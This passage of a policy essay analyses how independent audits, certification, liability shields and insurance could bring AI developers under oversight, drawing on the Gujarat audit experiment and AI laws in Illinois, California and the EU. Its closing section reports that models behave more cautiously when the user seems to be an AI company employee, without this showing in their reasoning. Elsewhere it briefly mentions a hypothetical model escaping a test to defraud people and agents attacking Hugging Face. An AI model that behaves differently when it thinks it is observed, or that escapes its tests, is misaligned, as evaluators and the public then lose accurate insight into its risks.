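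The result may not carry over fully to products. California's inspectors could order repairs and impose fines, which most outside evaluators can't do. An employer also pays for some of its workers' injuries through insurance premiums, while the victims of a dangerous product may be strangers whom its maker never compensates.

### What compulsion hides

When every firm must accept oversight, accepting it reveals nothing about a firm. Lennox and Pittman found that British lenders could learn from a company's decision to keep its audit, which was possible only because the company was free to drop it.

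When examination is mandatory, buyers no longer get a hint about a firm's safety from whether it volunteered. If the examiner publishes the results, buyers have direct evidence instead. If the results stay secret, the mandate may still prevent harm, but careful firms lose a way to distinguish themselves. They could still do so by buying a deeper examination than the law requires.

### A certifier that profits by revealing little

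The public may learn little even when firms must hire an examiner. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), Alessandro Lizzeri modelled a profit-seeking monopoly certifier that can measure quality perfectly and announces in advance what it will charge and reveal. He found that the certifier's most profitable policy can be to reveal almost nothing.

The street of six restaurants, with hygiene scores from 0 to 5, shows why. Suppose an owner gains 1 for each point customers believe the restaurant deserves. A certifier offers a certificate that any restaurant can buy and that doesn't show the score. If all six restaurants buy one, and customers assume that a restaurant without one has a 0, customers will expect a certified restaurant to have the average score of 2.5. Even the dirtiest restaurant will therefore pay up to 2.5 for a certificate, and the certifier can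 collect 15 in total.

If the certificate showed the exact score, a restaurant with a 0 would have no reason to buy it. A high fee would deter the middling restaurants too, and no fee would bring the certifier more than 6. The certifier earns more by withholding the scores and selling dirty restaurants the chance to look average. Customers then learn nothing, and no restaurant gains by cleaning its kitchen.

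Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn, but the buyers in his model know exactly what each certificate means. If buyers can't tell a strict certifier from a lenient one, firms have an incentive to choose the lenient one, and more competition could make certificates worse.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Lizzeri's certifier is honest about what it reveals, but many pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were not. The state required certain industrial plants to submit an outside audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

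The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements at randomly chosen plants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

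Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from changing who did the audits.

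The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The reductions came mainly from the plants with the highest emissions. One likely reason is that the regulator saved its harsh penalties for extreme violators, who now had to worry about being caught.

This is strong evidence that compulsory audits can help most where there is most to fix. Both groups of plants had to be audited, so the improvement came entirely from changing how auditors were chosen and paid. But the experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. The result also depended on a regulator that could punish plants once it had accurate readings.

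### Laws on auditing AI

Existing AI laws differ over whether an audit is compulsory and who chooses the auditor.

#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), now law, requires annual independent audits from 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York require none. The audit requirement covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliated companies. A developer with less revenue is exempt even if its model is equally dangerous. The requirement will probably cover xAI, which isn't publicly known to have let in any external evaluators.

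The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's main safety section, which requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer sets most of the framework's content, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following that framework, much as heavy polluters could pass a Responsible Care audit.

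The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results. But an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, and the law doesn't require anyone to repeat the auditor's checks. It does require a signed report that explains the methods, lists the people involved and discloses their conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days, so other experts may notice a careless audit.

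A developer that has no audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. If an honest audit could delay a major release by a month, a large developer might save money by paying the fine. But it could lose customers and government contracts because it would be breaking the law openly.

The developer may also be able to follow a federal standard instead, but Illinois accepts this only if that standard requires outside audits at least as strict as its own.

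#### California

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires AI developers to have an audit. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Developers can choose whether to hire one, and the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

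According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an earlier version of the law would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an approved organisation's standards. Without that protection, joining mainly gives a developer a certificate to show customers and a possible advantage in court. A careful developer gains more from both than one that expects a bad report, so the law is likely to attract the safer firms.

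The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether AI companies' internal controls comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Someone who had significant responsibility for the subject of an audit as an employee must wait 12 months before auditing it. These rules make audits more trustworthy but don't give reluctant developers a reason to want them.

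California may later require audits. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws create the infrastructure for future auditing requirements. If she is right, the state is sensibly building that infrastructure first, since a mandate without competent auditors would produce bad audits.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these companies since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

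The Commission can use this power when a company's documents aren't enough to determine whether it complies, or when it needs to investigate serious risks from one of the most capable models. It can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

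The European Commission can examine Meta's models even though Meta refused to sign the voluntary European code of practice, and it can also examine those a Chinese developer offers in Europe. But the Commission has no duty to evaluate every model regularly, and it may seldom use its power to send an evaluator the developer didn't pick. Illinois provides for an annual audit, but the developer picks the auditor.

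| Law | Who is covered | Who chooses the assessor | What happens if a developer refuses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in annual revenue | The developer | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state recognition | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Nothing | Signed; criteria for auditors due by 2028 |
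| California AB 1405 | Auditors that check compliance with state law | The developer, from registered auditors | Nothing under this law | Signed; registration compulsory from 2029 |
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | The Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million; possible withdrawal of the model | Enforceable since August 2026 |

The Institute for Law and AI reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five approved organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

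### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes keeping oversight voluntary but giving developers more incentive to accept it. The government would authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.

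Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company, because the provider of a technology with so many uses would otherwise be responsible for almost everything people do with it. He also argues that courts are a poor way to set AI safety standards, because judges and juries without relevant expertise would write them, awards for similar injuries vary widely, and only about half of the money paid out reaches victims.

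Ball thinks OpenAI should remain liable, even with certification, if a model escaped from a test and started defrauding people. By that reasoning, certification would not have protected the company from claims over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

#### Who would join

In the earlier worked example, where λ was 0.1 and the sales premium was 3, the high-risk firm would have lost 1.0 by accepting an examination. Now suppose that all the harm comes from customers' misuse, so a certified firm no longer pays for any of it. Joining saves the high-risk firm the full λpH, or 3, instead of the 1.5 it saved by having defects repaired. Its private gain rises to 0.5, so it joins. The low-risk firm gains only 0.1 more than before, because it had little liability to escape.

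Protection from lawsuits therefore appeals most to firms that expect to be sued. This helps if the certifier is strict, because the protection attracts firms that would otherwise stay away. But if another approved certifier finds only 10% of defects instead of 50%, the high-risk firm gains 4.1 by choosing the laxer certifier, assuming its customers pay the same premium. The examination then averts 3 units of harm instead of 15, and victims of the remaining harm can't sue.

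Developers with large American businesses and enough money to be worth suing, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, would gain the most. A Chinese developer with few assets in the United States would gain little, as would a developer so poorly funded that a large judgment would bankrupt it anyway. xAI might join, given how cheaply FAR.AI broke Grok's safeguards.

Developers that let anyone download their models are harder to predict. Ball expects courts to be tough on them because a company that runs its own model can always take more precautions. These developers would therefore value protection highly, but a certifier that required them to monitor how people use their models would exclude many of them, since they usually can't.

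#### Competing certifiers

The Institute for Law and AI's main objection is that developers would choose and pay their certifiers, giving certifiers a financial reason to keep standards low. Gujarat's old system shows how badly this arrangement can work. Ball answers that the government would authorise and oversee the certifiers, and his proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing by lowering their standards. He also wants several certifiers so that different approaches to safety can compete.

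Government oversight of the certifiers could work if it included repeat measurements like Gujarat's, so that a lenient certifier risked exposure. Licensing alone would probably not be enough, because it checks whether a certifier is competent, not whether it reports what it finds. Randomly assigning certifiers would be a more direct remedy, but it would take away developers' choice between approaches, which is one of the things Ball wants to preserve.

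The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have asked even less of developers. As introduced, the bill would have protected developers from liability for severe harms they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, provided that they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. No outsider would have had to check either document, so nearly every developer would accept the offer, including the riskiest.

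### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require AI developers to buy liability insurance. Developers would still choose their insurers, but an insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose its own money, whereas a certifier that did so might gain another customer.

Insurance also addresses harm too large for a developer to pay for. Reddy, discussing nuclear power in a newsletter, points out that once possible damages exceed everything a firm owns, further spending on safety no longer reduces the firm's expected costs. A premium based on the full insured loss makes that spending worthwhile again.

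Suppose the law requires the firms in the worked example to insure against enough harm to raise λ from 0.1 to 0.4. If the insurer can judge each firm's risk and lowers the premium when the firm repairs a defect, the high-risk firm gains 3.5 from an examination, more than either of the other two firms.

But an insurer that can't tell the firms apart must charge them all the same premium, 5.6 in this example. An examination then doesn't reduce a firm's premium, so firms lose even the small saving in compensation that it gave them without insurance. The high-risk firm would lose 2.5 by accepting an examination, compared with 1.0 without insurance. The table compares the possibilities, keeping the sales premium at 3.

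| Arrangement | Low-risk firm's private gain | Medium-risk firm's private gain | High-risk firm's private gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy (λ = 0.1) | 1.8 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Certification with protection from lawsuits | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Insurance priced by each firm's risk | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Insurance at the same price for all | 1.7 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* suggests that insurers are currently closer to the last row. Insurers can't see which AI models their customers use, how they control them, or whether they have the safeguards they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still didn't develop good ways to verify customers' security.

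CSIS describes insurance for businesses that use AI. There are far fewer frontier developers, so an insurer could afford to inspect each one, and could refuse to cover any that kept its inspectors out. If insurance were compulsory, a developer that was refused cover would have to find another insurer or stop operating. The insurance mandate would then indirectly require all covered developers to accept oversight. The nuclear industry's insurer has similar leverage when it requires operators to belong to INPO or an equivalent.

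The Institute for Law and AI also argues that an insurer can have better incentives than its customers. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant doesn't benefit from the protection this gives the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street does benefit from it. Similarly, an insurer covering several AI developers might pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

Insurance against AI catastrophes is hard to price even with good inspections. Insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen, and one flaw in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how catastrophe bonds could raise more money to cover losses. These bonds pay investors regular income, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Regulators could make the bonds a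 condition of a developer's licence. Investors would then have a reason to examine developers, but they would need the same inside access as insurers.

Insurance also relies on the law holding developers responsible, because an insurer has no reason to prevent harm for which nobody can make a claim. If Ball's protection from lawsuits covered most misuse, insurers would have much less reason to prevent misuse, so a government using both policies would have to decide which harms each one covers.

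### Assurance levels and demanding customers

Buyers can reward oversight only if they can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference visible. At higher levels, the auditor sees more of the company and relies less on its word.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is level 2, which requires more confidential information and covers risks across the whole company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at levels 3 and 4. A level 4 audit could rule out that the company had deceived the auditor about anything important.

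Levels could put some pressure on developers to disclose, whereas a missing hygiene sticker puts none on a business. If several leading developers displayed level 2, a customer could ask why another had only level 1. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create this pressure by requiring audits when they buy AI, especially for defence and health, and to clarify which AI risks insurers will cover.

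Whether a firm joined under these incentives would depend more on its customers than on its risk. Developers that sell to governments, banks and hospitals would join, probably including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that mainly serves consumers or gives its models away has no such contracts to lose, and might stay out however dangerous its models were. Government purchasing rules also influence only firms that want to sell to that government, so an American rule would do little to attract Alibaba.

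A developer could also treat the audit as a formality and choose the most lenient auditor that will award the required level. Brundage and colleagues anticipate this and propose standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, automatic expiry of outdated findings, and a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that conduct AI assessments, so they stand to benefit from more demand for audits. But the proposed body would also make their work harder, which is some evidence that they aren't simply promoting their services.

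The White House accord does not currently define who is qualified to assess a developer or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's company sells such assessments, but the omission is real and lets a reluctant developer comply with little effort.

### Finding and paying the evaluators

All these policies need evaluators, and there are few. If auditors sent a team of 20, the size INPO uses for a nuclear site, to each of eight developers at once, they would need 160 people, a large part of a field with a few hundred full-time staff.

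Adding generalist auditors may not help much. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He also thinks access to people matters more than access to documents, because an auditor who is given a million documents may accomplish no more than an auditor who is given none.

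Evaluators' methods are also unfinished. In August 2026, Transluce reported that AI models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The average effect was small, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. An embedded evaluator who tests a model from an employee's account might therefore see unusually good behaviour. The problem is harder to detect in newer models because their written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user.

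Closer access can also make evaluators less independent. Chiodo warns that auditors who share an office with a company's staff and join them for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, says the arrangement is likely to lead to "cultural capture".

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a solution to the payment problem that resembles Gujarat's. Each developer would contribute about 0.05% of what it invests in equipment and buildings for general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimated this contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them between companies after a set period, which should help with Chiodo's worry about friendships.

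The weakness of a central fund is that developers would decide whether to contribute. A developer that expects an honest assessor to find serious problems gains by staying out, especially if joining would prevent it from choosing a lenient one. Plants in Gujarat could not opt out because the audit was compulsory. A central fund is therefore much more useful alongside a law like the one in Illinois than in place of it.

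Random assignment of evaluators to developers will be difficult while evaluators are so specialised, since a biology expert can't replace someone who studies cyberattacks. A regulator could still choose at random which developers receive a deep audit each year and give the others a basic one. This would spread scarce experts across the industry, and every developer would have to prepare for a possible deep audit.
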